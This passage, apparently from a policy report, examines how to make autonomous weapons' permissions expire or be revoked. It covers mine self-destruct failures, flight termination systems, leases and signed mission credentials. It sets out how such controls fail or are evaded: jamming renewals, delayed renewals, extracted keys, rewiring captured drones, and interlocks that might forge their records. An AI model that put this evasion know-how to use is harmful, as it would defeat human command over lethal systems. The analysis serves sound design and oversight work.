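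As GAO noted, the Army's own field manual warned of a much higher failure rate, with 2–5% of scatterable mines failing to self-destruct as intended. For the Gulf War, that would mean roughly 2,400 to 5,900 mines. The duds the company found in one sector equal 1.7% of all the mines that US forces reported using. This is not a true failure rate, since GAO had no figures for duds in the other sectors or in Iraq, but it is much closer to the manual's range than to the Pentagon's claim. It would also be well within the 10% that the Protocol later allowed.

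The evidence on batteries is more limited. The Pentagon reported that tests of almost 67,000 self-destructing mines at a proving ground left no live mines. The count in Kuwait cannot confirm or refute this, because it does not show how many of the 1,977 mines could still detect a victim and fire. Former employees of the company described what they took to be Gator duds exploding with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and suspected that the desert heat had set them off. If they were right, a mine that can no longer detect a victim can still explode and kill someone.

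### Relying on the timer again

The reliability of these mechanisms matters more now that governments are loosening their restrictions on mines. In 2020 the Pentagon adopted a policy of using only "nonpersistent" mines, which self-destruct within 30 days and have a back-up mechanism. Officials estimated a six-in-a-million chance that an anti-personnel mine would remain active after its set period, The Washington Times (2020) reported. The Protocol's limit of one in 1,000 is more than 160 times higher. President Biden restored a near-total ban on American use outside Korea in 2022, but in late 2024 his administration sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine. FCNL, a Quaker lobbying group, notes that these were also "non-persistent".

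Pete Hegseth's memo of 2 December 2025 rescinded the Department of War's (the renamed Pentagon's) rules for carrying out Biden's landmine policy and ordered a review to recommend a new policy within 90 days. One aim was to lift the geographic limits on use, according to the Daily Herald's *Hegseth reverses land mine policy to allow use of controversial weapon*. FCNL describes the result as a return to the 2020 position. If so, the case for using mines anywhere in the world depends on their self-destruct mechanisms and batteries.

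The Ottawa Convention, or Mine Ban Treaty, bans anti-personnel mines whether or not they expire. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the short-lived mines that Washington offered Ukraine as prohibited by the treaty. If a country leaves the Ottawa Convention but stays in the amended Protocol, the main legal safeguard is again expiry or a guarded fence. Lithuania has also left the separate convention on cluster munitions. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which reissued the M85 study, cites that withdrawal in rejecting claims that better self-destruct mechanisms now minimise the humanitarian problem. The charity maintains that no cluster munition on the market or in development changes the study's main conclusions.

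The US Army is also automating mine-laying. Sampson (2026) reported in *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* that soldiers tested a driverless version of the truck-mounted Volcano dispenser at Camp Grayling, Michigan, in May 2026, and that it laid two minefields without human assistance. A Volcano can spread up to 960 mines over about 32 acres (13 hectares). At the field manual's failure rate, between 19 and 48 of those mines would still be there after the timer ran out.

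### Who is there before the time runs out

Expiry limits how long a weapon can attack, but not whom it attacks in that time. A mine set for 15 days is as dangerous to a farmer on the 14th day as on the first. Other rules in the Protocol address the risk to civilians. They forbid placing mines where the expected civilian harm would be excessive, and require armies to record where the mines are and, unless circumstances do not permit, to warn civilians in advance. Armies must apply most of these rules before or during laying, based on what they know then. If a ceasefire begins on the second day, the mines stay live for another 13 days. A lease, which lapses unless somebody keeps renewing it, would let them disarm sooner, but it would need a communications link that mines like the Gator do not have.

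Expiry can also fail to protect people who do not know when it will happen. According to an Army review that GAO cites, the US Air Force flew more than 35 Gator missions in the Gulf War without reporting or recording them, and American ground units moved through minefields they did not know about. Bomb-disposal teams who knew about the mines added 50 percent to the longest timer setting and waited 22 days before going near them. The military's own reviews suggested, among other improvements, a mine that troops could switch off and on from a distance. This would add revocation to expiry, so that commanders could open a lane for their own side without waiting for the timer.

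The drone sent after radar trucks has permission to search for 40 minutes, compared with a mine's limit of 15 days. Like the mine, it has a backup if its clock fails, because the search will end when its battery or fuel runs out. But the drone can strike anything that resembles a radar truck across 24 square kilometres, while a mine threatens only those who come near it.

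## Permission that ends when a signal stops: test-range destruct systems and leases

Nobody can shorten the timer on a Gator mine once an aircraft has dropped it, but safety staff on a test range can end a missile's flight by radio at any moment. Some vehicles also end the flight automatically if the radio signal disappears. Engineers could use the same idea to give an autonomous weapon a permission that lasts only while somebody keeps renewing it.

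### A receiver with one job

A missile that veers off course could come down on a town. If a range's safety office judges the danger serious enough, the missile must carry a flight termination system, which includes a radio receiver, a power supply and some means of ending the flight. The system can split a rocket motor with explosive charges, shut off liquid fuel with valves, or move an aircraft's control surfaces so that it can no longer glide. The charges on each of the space shuttle's solid-fuel boosters would have cut open the motor case along 70% of its length, according to NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems*.

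American test ranges use the *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) from the Range Commanders Council, which sets common rules for military and NASA ranges. The standard gives the range's safety staff control of the flight termination system. The team testing the missile needs their approval to activate the system, so the people who would lose the missile do not decide whether to destroy it. The drone commander in the earlier example has no such check, because the commander both ordered the attack and decides whether to call it off.

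The termination system must work even if other systems on the vehicle fail. A faulty guidance computer is one of the most likely reasons for ending a flight, and a stop command sent through that computer might never take effect. The receiver therefore has its own power and a direct connection to the arming devices. Drones with an autopilot need a termination link separate from the link that steers them. The steering link can serve as a backup, but it must not be able to override the termination link.

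The standard also requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999, with 95% confidence. Showing this by trials alone would take about 3,000 successes in a row, because a system that worked exactly 99.9% of the time would have a 5% chance of passing that many (0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05). No missile programme could afford this. The standard instead treats the requirement as met if designers follow its rules on design, component tests and pre-flight checks, so the figure is a prediction, not an observed success rate. Most of the system is duplicated, with separate batteries and cables, and the two copies sit as far apart as possible so that one accident is unlikely to destroy both.

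### A false order over the Mojave

Standard receivers respond to combinations of audio tones. One combination arms the system and another ends the flight, and the receiver ignores the second unless it has already received the first. This makes it unlikely that stray noise will destroy a missile, but it does not stop somebody else from sending the right tones.

On 29 March 1999 a Global Hawk, a $45 million US Air Force surveillance drone, crashed after receiving a termination signal from Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada. FlightGlobal reported that Nellis was outside the area where staff were coordinating radio frequencies for the flight. Time's *The Pentagon Capers* reported that a second Air Force team, more than 100 miles away, had been trying out the termination command for another test. Although nothing was wrong with the drone, it shut down its engine, rolled onto its back and dived into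 the California desert. NASA's *Inadvertent activation of a flight termination system* (1999) records that the drone received both the arm and the destruct commands, so requiring two commands did not prevent the crash.

Tow and Arce (2008), in *Enhanced Flight Termination System (EFTS) Flight Demonstration and Results*, list this crash and another false termination, in 2001, among the events that led the ranges to develop an encrypted command. The encryption was meant to prove who had sent the command. It did not need to keep the command secret because, as the Range Commanders Council's *Enhanced Flight Termination System Study* (2002) put it, "an exploding missile is not a subtle event". Each message also identifies the range, the transmitter and the vehicle, and contains a counter so that replayed recordings of old messages can be detected.

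The proof relies on a secret key shared by the transmitter and receiver. The receiver uses the key to decrypt a block of 64 binary digits, and in the study's example, 40 of those digits must match the values the receiver checks for. A block from somebody without the key decrypts to an effectively random string, so its chance of passing is one in 2^40, or about one in 1.1 trillion. In October 2007 range staff used the new system to end the flight of an air-to-air missile. The study left each programme to decide whether to use encryption.

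### When the tone stops

Some vehicles have a fail-safe that ends the flight if the command link is lost. The ground station sends a monitor tone or a stream of messages, and a timer on the vehicle starts when these stop arriving. The timer resets if they resume before it runs out; otherwise, the receiver itself issues the arm and terminate commands.

The Range Commanders Council requires designers to base the timer's length on the vehicle's performance. If a town were three kilometres away, a missile travelling at 1,000 metres per second would reach it in three seconds and a drone at 30 metres per second would take 100 seconds, so the drone's timer could be far longer.

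This kind of fail-safe will sometimes destroy a vehicle that was flying correctly, and the standard requires the vehicle's owner to formally accept that risk. Designers can reduce the risk by wiring the two receivers together so that neither ends the flight while the other still has a signal. This protects against the failure of one receiver, but not against a hill or jammer that blocks the signal to both.

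The ranges are more flexible with experimental drones. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018), which is advisory, allows a drone that loses its control link to fly home or follow an emergency route. Range staff should first verify that the drone's software will keep it inside its assigned airspace, and over unpopulated ground if the safety case depends on that. They can also require an independent termination system.

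### Limits carried on board

In newer systems, an autonomous flight termination unit on the vehicle compares the vehicle's position and behaviour with limits that staff loaded before launch, and ends the flight if the vehicle breaks them. One reason for the change is that a safety officer may have only 2.5 seconds to interpret the data and decide, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *A Better Backup Plan for the Unthinkable*. In NASA's *Range Safety Group Sets Sights on Autonomous Flight Systems Policy* (2016), a NASA programme manager described the field as "getting away from 'man-in-the-loop' type systems".

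Mobility Engineering Technology also reported that every vehicle launching from a federal range would need such a unit from 2025. But the Range Commanders Council's June 2025 standard lets an onboard unit replace the radio command only with specific approval for each mission, vehicle and range. The unit also needs at least two independent sources of tracking data, because a fault in a single source could make it destroy a good rocket or let a stray one fly on.

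An onboard unit could confine an armed drone to its rectangle without a radio link. But it could enforce only the limits people set before launch, so it would not end the attack if refugees had stopped beside the trucks.

### Permission on loan

The loss-of-signal timer is a simple form of lease, a computing term for a permission that lapses after a short fixed time unless somebody renews it. An engineer's review on emptysqua.re, *Leases*, traces timed leases to a 1989 paper by Gray and Cheriton about computers that keep temporary copies of files from a central server.

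A lease lets a workstation rely on its copy of a file only for a fixed term. If somebody else wants to change the original during that term, the server can send a request for the workstation to give up its copy, so that it doesn't go on using the old version as if it were current. If the server gets no reply, because the workstation has crashed or the network is down, it waits for the lease to end and then makes the change. Gray and Cheriton found that such failures "affect performance, not correctness". Nobody works from an outdated file, though people may have to wait for the lease to end, which takes less time when leases are short.

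On a drone mission, headquarters would take the place of the server, and the drone's permission would take the place of the copied file. The commander would withdraw the permission by not renewing it. Without a lease, a commander who sends a withdrawal at 14:15 and gets no reply has to treat the drone as dangerous until the order expires at 14:40. With a five-minute lease, the commander could send help to the refugees soon after 14:20 without hearing from the drone, provided its clock and software were working.

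Short-lived certificates apply the same idea to digital signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular holder, such as a website or a command post. If someone steals the key, the issuer can add the certificate to a revocation list, but this helps only if the computers that rely on the certificate get the latest list. A computer that can't get it must either reject a certificate that may be good or accept one whose key may be stolen. Web browsers have often accepted the certificate, so an attacker who can block the list can keep using the stolen key. If a certificate is valid for only a few days or hours, the list is largely unnecessary, because the issuer can let the certificate expire and decline to replace it.

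### What silence can mean

A lease limits the damage from a lost link, but the drone still cannot determine whether the commander wants the attack. Suppose it has received no valid message since 14:15. The enemy may have jammed a message withdrawing permission, or may be jamming renewals from a commander who still wants the attack.

1. What the drone does can depend only on the instructions it already has, what its sensors detect, and the messages it receives.
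2. Its instructions are the same in both cases, the trucks look the same, and no message arrives.
3. The drone must therefore behave the same way in both cases.
4. If it attacks, it will also attack when the commander has withdrawn the permission.
5. If it holds fire, it will also hold fire when the commander wants the attack, and an enemy can stop it with a jammer.

A drone can often detect jamming, because a jammer fills the channel with noise, but it cannot tell from the noise whether the commander has withdrawn permission. A drone with a rule to carry on whenever it detects jamming would therefore carry on after a jammed withdrawal too. Better sensors help if the commander's reason for withdrawing permission is visible from the air. Software that recognised the refugees could hold fire on its own, but it could not detect a ceasefire. Additional radio links make silence rarer, but when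 silence does occur, the drone can infer no more from it than before.

Someone therefore has to decide in advance which mistake is worse. Let *r* be the chance that the commander has withdrawn the permission, given that the drone has heard nothing. Let *C* be the harm from an attack after withdrawal, and *M* the loss from abandoning an attack that the commander still wants. The drone should carry on only if *r* × *C* is less than (1 − *r*) × *M*. If *r* is 1%, it should stop if attacking after withdrawal would be more than 99 times as bad as abandoning an attack the commander still wants.

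*r* also grows the longer the silence lasts, since a commander is more likely to have changed their mind after an hour than after a minute. This is the argument for a lease, which lets the drone carry on through a short silence but makes it stop after a long one.

Civil aviation has a similar rule. Sierra Leone's regulations for remotely piloted aircraft, which are based on an international standard, treat a break in the control link as only an interruption until a set "decision time" has passed (SLCAA, *Communication Systems and Procedures Relating to Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems C2 Link*, 2024).

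### Five minutes or an hour

Suppose headquarters sends a renewal every 30 seconds, and each renewal makes the permission valid until five minutes after the renewal was sent. If the commander stops the renewals at 14:15, the permission ends by 14:20. It lasts at most five minutes after the withdrawal, plus any clock error, so a drone whose clock was two seconds slow would stop by 14:20:02. The refugees would be in danger for about five minutes instead of 25.

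An attack already under way could continue past this limit. *Federated Single-Agent Robotics* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for fleets of cooperating robots in which withdrawing a robot's authority affects its next task but does not interrupt the current one. An armed drone built that way could start its dive one second before its lease expired and strike afterwards. To enforce the limit, designers would have to make the drone break off its dive or prevent it from starting an attack it could not finish in time.

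The drawback of a short lease is that the drone may lose a permission that the commander wants it to keep. This happens when ten renewals in a row fail to arrive. If each renewal arrives with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that a particular ten all fail is (1 − *p*)^10. The chance of a lapse at some point in a 40-minute mission is much higher, because the mission's 80 renewals contain 71 overlapping runs of ten.

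| Chance that each renewal arrives | Chance that a particular ten all fail | Chance of at least one lapse in 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 20% | 11% | 88% |
| 5% | 60% | over 99% |

A longer lease can work over a worse link. A one-hour lease would lapse only if 120 renewals in a row failed, and even if only 5% arrived, the chance of that would be 0.2% (0.95^120). But a withdrawn order could then remain in force for up to an hour. A one-hour lease would be pointless for the radar mission, because the order itself lasts only 40 minutes.

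Headquarters can still send an explicit withdrawal, and on a fair link this works faster than waiting for the lease to expire. If half of all messages arrive and headquarters sends the withdrawal every 30 seconds, it has an 87.5% chance of getting through by the third attempt, one minute after the first. The lease matters most when the link is too poor for repeated messages to get through quickly.

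All these figures assume that each loss is independent, but jamming blocks many renewals in a row. If an enemy alternates ten minutes of jamming with ten minutes of silence, half the renewals arrive, as in the first row of the table, but the permission lapses in every period of jamming. If the enemy alternated every four minutes instead, half would still arrive and the permission would never lapse. For a jammed link, designers need to know how long the gaps last, because the average share of messages that get through is a poor guide to whether the permission will lapse.

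An enemy who learns the length of the lease can make it lapse by jamming for slightly longer. A longer lease forces the enemy to jam for longer, which gives the other side more time to find the jammer. Sending renewals by a second route, such as a satellite or a relay aircraft, also helps if the enemy cannot easily block both. In Ukraine, where jamming is routine, a five-minute lease on a single radio link might lapse on many missions.

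### Attacks on the stop channel

Gray and Cheriton limited their guarantee to "non-Byzantine" failures, in which computers may crash and messages may go missing but no participant behaves arbitrarily or maliciously. A weapon's designers have to assume that an enemy will interfere with both renewals and stop orders.

An enemy could deliberately send a false stop order like the one that accidentally crashed the Global Hawk. The standard defence is to sign or encrypt the order and name the vehicle it is for. With a lease, the enemy does not need to forge an order, because jamming the renewals has the same effect. The Range Commanders Council acknowledged that encryption does not protect against jamming.

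The ranges instead rely on transmitters of a kilowatt or more, because their receivers lock onto the strongest signal. A drone over enemy territory loses this advantage because it is often closer to the jammer than to its own headquarters. In open air, signal strength falls with the square of distance, so a jammer five kilometres away needs only a hundredth of the power of a transmitter 50 kilometres away to match its signal strength at the drone.

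**Replayed and delayed renewals.** An enemy might want a drone to keep attacking, perhaps because the drone has strayed over the troops of the side that launched it. A counter in each message stops the enemy from replaying old renewals, but not from delaying new ones. The enemy can record a renewal while blocking the drone from receiving it, then send it ten minutes later, and the drone will accept it because the number is still new. The lease must therefore run from the sending time written inside the signed message, not from when the message arrives.

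If a lease is measured from the time it was sent, an attacker could use counterfeit satellite signals to change the drone's clock and end the permission early or prolong it. The crew can prevent this by setting an onboard clock before launch and having the drone ignore outside corrections. An ordinary quartz clock that drifts by 20 parts in a million would be wrong by only 0.006 seconds after five minutes. The drone can still compare this clock with satellite time and treat a large difference as a sign of interference.

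**Captured keys.** The encrypted system on American ranges uses the same secret key in the transmitter and the receiver, so anyone who extracted the key from a receiver could send valid commands. Ranges can manage this risk by keeping the equipment in locked cabinets or controlled rooms, as Tow and Arce describe. A drone that an enemy may capture should carry only a public key, which can be used to verify commands but not to create them.

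The enemy might also capture the command post that signs the renewals. If the post's signing certificate lasts only six hours, higher headquarters can decline to renew it, and the drones will reject the post's signatures after it expires. Until then, the enemy could renew or cancel permissions. Requiring signatures from two separate posts would make this harder, but it would also give the enemy two links to jam.

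### What the weapon does when it stops

Once the permission has lapsed, the weapon still has to do something, and each option is dangerous in some circumstances.

Holding fire is the easiest option to reverse. The drone keeps flying and can resume the attack if a renewal arrives, so a lapse may delay the attack by only a few minutes. But the drone still carries a live warhead, and it will come down wherever it is when its battery runs out. For a defensive weapon, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice. If a gun that protects a base from rockets stops firing because its link has failed, the next rocket may kill people on the base.

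The weapon could instead fall back to a lower autonomy mode, in which a person approves each attack. This suits a slow but working link, a commander who has doubts about the mission but does not want to end it, or a gun whose crew are sitting beside it. A distant drone under heavy jamming would in effect hold fire, because approvals could not reach it. A hurried approval from an operator who has not been following the mission may be a weak safeguard.

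Returning to base saves the drone and takes it away from the target, but it also brings a live warhead towards the crew, possibly over towns or past friendly air defences that may mistake it for an enemy. To find its way back, the drone needs to know where it is, and the enemy may be jamming satellite navigation as well as the radio link. Civil regulators want aircraft that lose their link to behave predictably. *Standardized Lost C2 Link Procedures for Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2023), guidance from the American aviation standards body RTCA, is partly meant to achieve this. In war, a predictable route home could lead the enemy to the launch site.

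Self-destruction keeps the drone out of enemy hands and ensures that it will not attack later, but it is final. The Range Commanders Council requires termination to be irrevocable and the debris to endanger no protected area. Ranges can meet the debris requirement because they plan flights around such areas. A drone over a battlefield may have people beneath it, and if it blew up above the refugees, it could kill the people the commander was trying to protect. A self-destruct rule would also let an enemy destroy a whole group of drones by jamming them for longer than the lease.

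Designers can combine these responses, starting with the one that is easiest to undo. The radar drone could hold fire when its lease ran out at 14:20, then wait ten minutes in case the renewals resumed. At 14:30 it could fly to empty ground the crew had chosen before launch and destroy itself there. If the enemy were also jamming its navigation, the drone might not find that ground, so the crew would need to decide before launch whether it should then destroy itself where it was or circle until its battery ran out.

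## Published designs for signed mission permissions

A lease limits how long a weapon may rely on a permission, but someone still has to write the permission, and the weapon must be able to check who wrote it. Outsiders may be unable to tell whether a weapon is acting on its own. According to Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, lethal autonomy might be just a setting on a weapon that people otherwise operate by remote control. Several published designs would tie that setting to a named person and to limits that person has approved.

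### Orders written for a time out of contact

Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, proposes that commanders complete an "advance control directive" before they send out an autonomous system that will be out of contact for some time. Devitt bases the idea on the advance care directives that patients have used since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding or resuscitation near the end of life, when they may no longer be able to speak for themselves. Like the patient, the commander decides in advance, with expert advice, what should happen later.

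The directive would describe the weapon and its weaknesses, the terrain and weather it can cope with, the missions it may carry out, the legal rules, and the commander's goals and tolerance of risk. It would make the manufacturer responsible for functions it designed and the commander responsible for behaviour the commander authorised. It would also cover safety procedures, the recovery of damaged machines and the records the weapon must keep. For the radar mission, the commander would have to decide before launch what the drone should do if it lost a sensor or ran short of fuel.

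Commanders would first rehearse in simulation, at a speed people can follow. Planners would slow down a cyber defence that acts faster than anyone can think, and speed up a long undersea patrol on which almost nothing happens. Devitt holds that people are morally responsible for a decision only if they make it freely, know enough about the circumstances and are able to act on it. These conditions are hard to meet in the second before a strike. A commander who signs days earlier may be able to meet them, but not after receiving only part of the relevant information.

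A team including lawyers and engineers would help write the directive, but Devitt wants specific people to answer for what the weapon does, because an attack is a political act that other countries will judge. Senior commanders would have to understand the directives of the units below them and accept ultimate responsibility for their use.

Devitt reports extensive evidence that advance care directives in medicine fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and unpredictably. Devitt replies that a machine can be limited to a few functions and cannot change its mind or depart from what the commander authorised. That answers a worry about disobedience, but it doesn't address unforeseen changes in the situation. Doctors and relatives who read a directive can at least notice that the patient had a different situation in mind, but the drone has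 nobody aboard to notice when refugees stop beside the trucks.

Devitt offers a method and leaves each country to decide the contents. Australia, the case study, has not committed to the idea. A more recent paper with the same main title, *Meaningful Human Command* (2026), adds a check that the machine has interpreted its orders correctly. In its example, a commander orders a ground robot to carry an injured soldier to safety and to report back if a detour adds more than 5% to the journey time. Before leaving, the robot repeats the mission, its chosen route and the main limits, as a human subordinate would. Repeating the orders could expose a misunderstanding, but it does not let the robot verify who gave them.

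### One permission, from commander to swarm member

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the machine checks its own permission. The system, called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), is a general scheme for AI agents. Much of it concerns business, such as software that makes payments for a bank, but one part applies it to defence.

The armed forces would first register the drone. The record links the drone to a legal person, here the defence organisation, and contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the drone's identity and state. Later checks compare the drone with that fingerprint, which should reveal a software update that nobody reviewed. An unauthorised update can end the drone's permission. A separate document names the officer accountable for the drone and sets out the authority delegated to the drone. Australian defence policy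 already requires an accountable officer for every function that uses AI.

The mission plan is an ordinary operation order with code added. For example, next to the paragraph that confines the attack to the rectangle, the planner adds a rule that a computer can check against the drone's position. The approving officer signs the plan cryptographically. For some kinds of attack, the plan can also require separate approvals from a commander and a legal officer. Each contributes part of a credential, and the attack cannot go ahead until the parts are combined.

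Before launch, a control server sends the drone a signed package containing its credential and the rules it will need when it is out of contact. An onboard component called the "legal interlock" checks each proposed action against those rules before the drone carries it out. It can allow the action, deny it, forward the question to the server or escalate it to a person. On a physical machine, a dedicated chip applies the rules.

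If the commander sends a lead drone and six smaller ones after the radar trucks, the lead drone can pass part of its permission to each of the others in a delegated credential. Delegation can narrow a permission but never widen it, a rule Blycha and colleagues call the permission ceiling.

| Who holds the permission | Area | Ends | Targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead drone, under the commander's plan | 6 × 4 km | 14:40 | Radar vehicles |
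| Drone 3, under the lead drone | Western 3 × 4 km | 14:25 | Radar vehicles that are transmitting |

The ceiling requires *D* ⊆ *L* ⊆ *M*, where *M* is the set of actions the commander's plan permits, *L* the set permitted to the lead drone and *D* the set permitted to drone 3. Drone 3 may therefore do only what the lead drone may also do, and the commander must have permitted all of it. A credential from the lead drone that let drone 3 hunt until 14:50 would break this rule. The rule applies however long the chain is, so no drone in it can hold a permission that the commander did not give.

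But this limits only what each drone may do. If the plan allows four strikes and six drones each receive permission for up to four, they could carry out 24 without any drone exceeding its limit. Blycha and colleagues therefore add a mandate for the whole group, with limits on its combined conduct. Drones that cannot communicate cannot keep a shared count, so a commander who expects jamming would need to divide the total before launch. The commander could give four of the drones one strike each, for example, but if one of those four crashed, its strike would go unused.

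Qin and colleagues use a stricter rule for civilian robot fleets. If robot A may give tasks to robot B, and B may give tasks to C, A still needs separate permission to give tasks to C. Each robot also applies its own rules to any request. This makes it harder for authority to spread by accident, but a commander directing a large swarm would have to arrange many more permissions.

### When the link is lost midway

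Suppose jamming cuts drone 3 off at 14:10. It keeps checking each action against its onboard rules, which requires no link. At 14:15 the commander hears about the refugees and withdraws the permission. The server cancels the lead drone's credential, which automatically invalidates the six credentials derived from it. The lead drone receives the message at 14:16 and stops.

Drone 3 does not receive the withdrawal. If it finds a transmitting radar in its half of the rectangle at 14:18, every test on board still passes and it can attack, three minutes after the commander withdrew the permission. Its own permission lapses at 14:25, the early deadline set by the lead drone. That deadline cuts the time in which drone 3 could attack after the withdrawal from 25 minutes to ten.

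Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that a machine out of contact keeps its authority until it reaches the limits in its plan. Their system records both when the permission legally ended and when the machine stopped. This record would help an inquiry establish what happened, but it would not protect the refugees.

A "call-home" clause, which requires regular contact with the control server, could shorten the gap. It works like the leases described earlier. If the plan allowed four minutes of silence, drone 3 would lose its authority at 14:14. The contact has to be with the server because, if contact with the lead drone were enough, seven drones cut off from headquarters together could keep one another's permissions valid.

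If a withdrawal reaches the drone, AULA has the chip block further action under the plan, whatever the drone's main software is doing. This protects against faulty software but not against jamming, which can keep the withdrawal from arriving.

Blycha and colleagues illustrate this with an unarmed drone on a fictional search-and-rescue exercise in the mountains. Four rules run on the drone. The other two run on the server, which applies them to the drone's records once the link returns. The mountains interrupt the link in this scenario, but an enemy could time an interruption for when permission was likely to be withdrawn.

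One of AULA's main safeguards in business would not work in an attack. If a company cancels its payment software's credential, other companies' systems refuse to deal with the software, so it can achieve little even if it keeps running. A drone needs no such cooperation from its target, such as a radar truck. Blycha and colleagues list actions with no counterparty to check credentials among the risks that their threat model still has to address. Allied systems could refuse to share targeting data with a drone whose credential had been cancelled, but stopping the attack would depend almost entirely on the drone's onboard check.

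### Capability and permission

In *ARC*, Eide and Holt (2026) object that people treat a robot's ability to do a job as permission to do it. Their civilian scheme, Autonomous Robotics Compliance, separately checks whether the AI model respects physical safety limits in tests, whether the complete robot has the skills the work requires, and whether this particular robot may do this kind of task at this site. A care-home robot may be physically able to hand a resident insulin, but if it has no permission to give medicines, it should decline and call a nurse.

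Each permission covers one robot, one class of task and one site, with a named person responsible. It also sets a level of autonomy from 0 (remote control) to 5, though Eide and Holt provide no way to reach level 5. Robots that keep learning after their assessment have lower maximum levels, because they may no longer behave as they did when tested. If a robot stops meeting the conditions, its permission is suspended and it drops one level without waiting for a person to decide.

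Eide and Holt propose that a robot should earn permission for conditional autonomy in an institution such as a care home by completing at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, which allows one intervention in 400 hours. This is a weak test because, if interventions occur independently, a robot that really needed 1.2 per 100 hours, almost five times the limit, would still have about a 5% chance of passing. Eide and Holt say the thresholds have not yet been validated.

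Separating ability from permission suits weapons well. For example, a drone able to hunt radar trucks anywhere would have permission to do so only within one rectangular area. Earning permission through supervised hours suits weapons less, because an enemy will change its vehicles and decoys once it learns what the drone looks for. Eide and Holt do not count experience in an institution towards work in a private home, and by the same reasoning hours on a test range should count for little on a battlefield. Under their procedure for handling problems, the robot finally notifies the responsible person and waits for help, but a jammed drone cannot notify anyone.

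The AULA paper cites tests by Google DeepMind in which all the leading AI models of 2025 had safety violation rates of at least 30% when they had to consider a robot's physical limits, physics and camera images together. Newer models have replaced those, but the result supports AULA's choice to enforce limits in a separate component, so that a weapon's safety does not depend on its AI model following instructions.

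### A valid signature and a cardboard truck

A signature can prove who approved attacks on radar vehicles, but not that the object in front of the drone is a radar vehicle. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when the only objects present are cardboard cut-outs of wheels, made to fool it. The confidence figure measures how well the image fits what the software learned in training, and fog or a decoy can make it misleading.

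Good recognition software can also make many mistakes when real targets are rare. Suppose the rectangle contains four radar trucks and 200 other vehicles, and the software recognises 95% of the radar trucks but mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for radar trucks. On average it would pick out 3.8 radar trucks and two other vehicles. About a third of its targets would be wrong (2 / 5.8 ≈ 34%), even though the drone would have a valid signed permission for every attack.

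AULA can reject sensor data that fails a check of its origin or integrity. This protects against forged images but not physical decoys, since a genuine image of a cardboard truck would pass. Blycha and colleagues leave legal judgements about distinction and proportionality to the commander and the legal officer, and accept that the weapon would still need the legal review that international law requires.

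The order itself may be badly judged. If the planner limits the place, time and type of target but forgets to include a rule about nearby civilians, the drone can attack a truck surrounded by refugees without breaking any rule. Blycha and colleagues concede that their rules do not constrain anything the drafter leaves out, and that poorly drafted rules can do more harm than they prevent.

Adding more rules may not be enough. In *Trust or Bust*, Cools and Maathuis (2024) reviewed 45 articles on autonomous weapons from 2013 to 2023 and reported that attempts to turn rules of engagement and humanitarian law into software had mostly failed. They found no practical way for software to judge whether an attack is proportionate. AI has improved greatly since then, and better software might count the people around a truck. But judging proportionality also requires knowing how much destroying the truck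 matters at that moment, which may depend on news that has not reached the drone.

Blycha and colleagues have two replies. Software can compare a proposed action with a standard written in ordinary language, and the system can send doubtful cases to a person. The second reply requires a working communications link and an attentive person. Planners would have to make the drone treat an unanswered question as a refusal in case the link fails. AULA limits how many questions reach the reviewer and records who gave each approval, but its designers accept that they cannot guarantee the quality of the reviewer's judgement.

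Requiring two officers to approve an attack helps most when they make different mistakes. The second approval adds little if the same bad intelligence report misleads both officers, just as the second mechanism in a mine adds little if one fault disables both. Blycha and colleagues make the same point about their safeguards in general, and try to spread them across different mechanisms, AI models and organisations.

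### Altered drones

An enemy who captures a drone can examine and alter it. AULA keeps the credential inside the chip, so that nobody can extract it for use in another machine, and cancels it once headquarters knows the drone is lost. But any other drone that was out of contact would not receive the cancellation, and might accept the captured drone as friendly until its credential expired.

The enemy might also bypass the chip by rewiring the drone so that the warhead responds directly to a new computer, in which case it would not need a valid permission. A cheap drone has less room than a nuclear weapon for building the lock deep into the arming chain.

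Software checks can detect some alterations. *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies* (2025) describes remote attestation, in which a machine proves to a trusted verifier that its software is unaltered. In one version for swarms, each drone compares its own software with an approved copy and shares the result, and a protected area of its processor authenticates the messages. This version needs working links between the drones and does not detect changes to the wiring outside the processor.

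Another approach is to watch how a drone behaves. *Secure UAV Swarms in Low-Altitude Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes mixing small tests into a drone's real work, such as an order to fly quickly to a certain point, and using each result to update the estimated chance that the drone is hostile. Suppose 5% of drones are hostile and fail a test 40% of the time, while the rest fail 5% of the time. One failure raises the chance that a drone is hostile to about 30%, and a second raises it to 77%. But if jamming made the other drones fail 35% of the time, two failures would raise it only to about 6%. A hostile drone might also behave well for a while, so the design combines judgements from several members of the swarm.

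### Proof after the attack

Signed permissions could also serve as evidence. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that secure records can help prove that people controlled attacks by armed uncrewed vehicles. An AULA record would include the version of the plan, the result of each check, a fingerprint of the data used in each check and the officer who approved the plan. An inquiry could then determine whether a drone broke its rules or followed a bad order.

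A drone that dives into its target destroys any record it carries. The signed plan would survive at headquarters, so investigators could still learn who approved the attack. They would not know what the drone had detected unless it transmitted its records before impact, which jamming could prevent. A fingerprint of an image can prove that a surviving copy is unaltered, but investigators cannot reconstruct the image from the fingerprint. AULA's optional "black box" recording would provide fuller evidence, but it too would be destroyed unless it left the drone before the strike.

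The reliability of the records also depends on the interlock that makes them. Blycha and colleagues say their threat model must still cover an interlock that forges or suppresses its own records, and a control server whose operator is malicious or unavailable.

### What has been built

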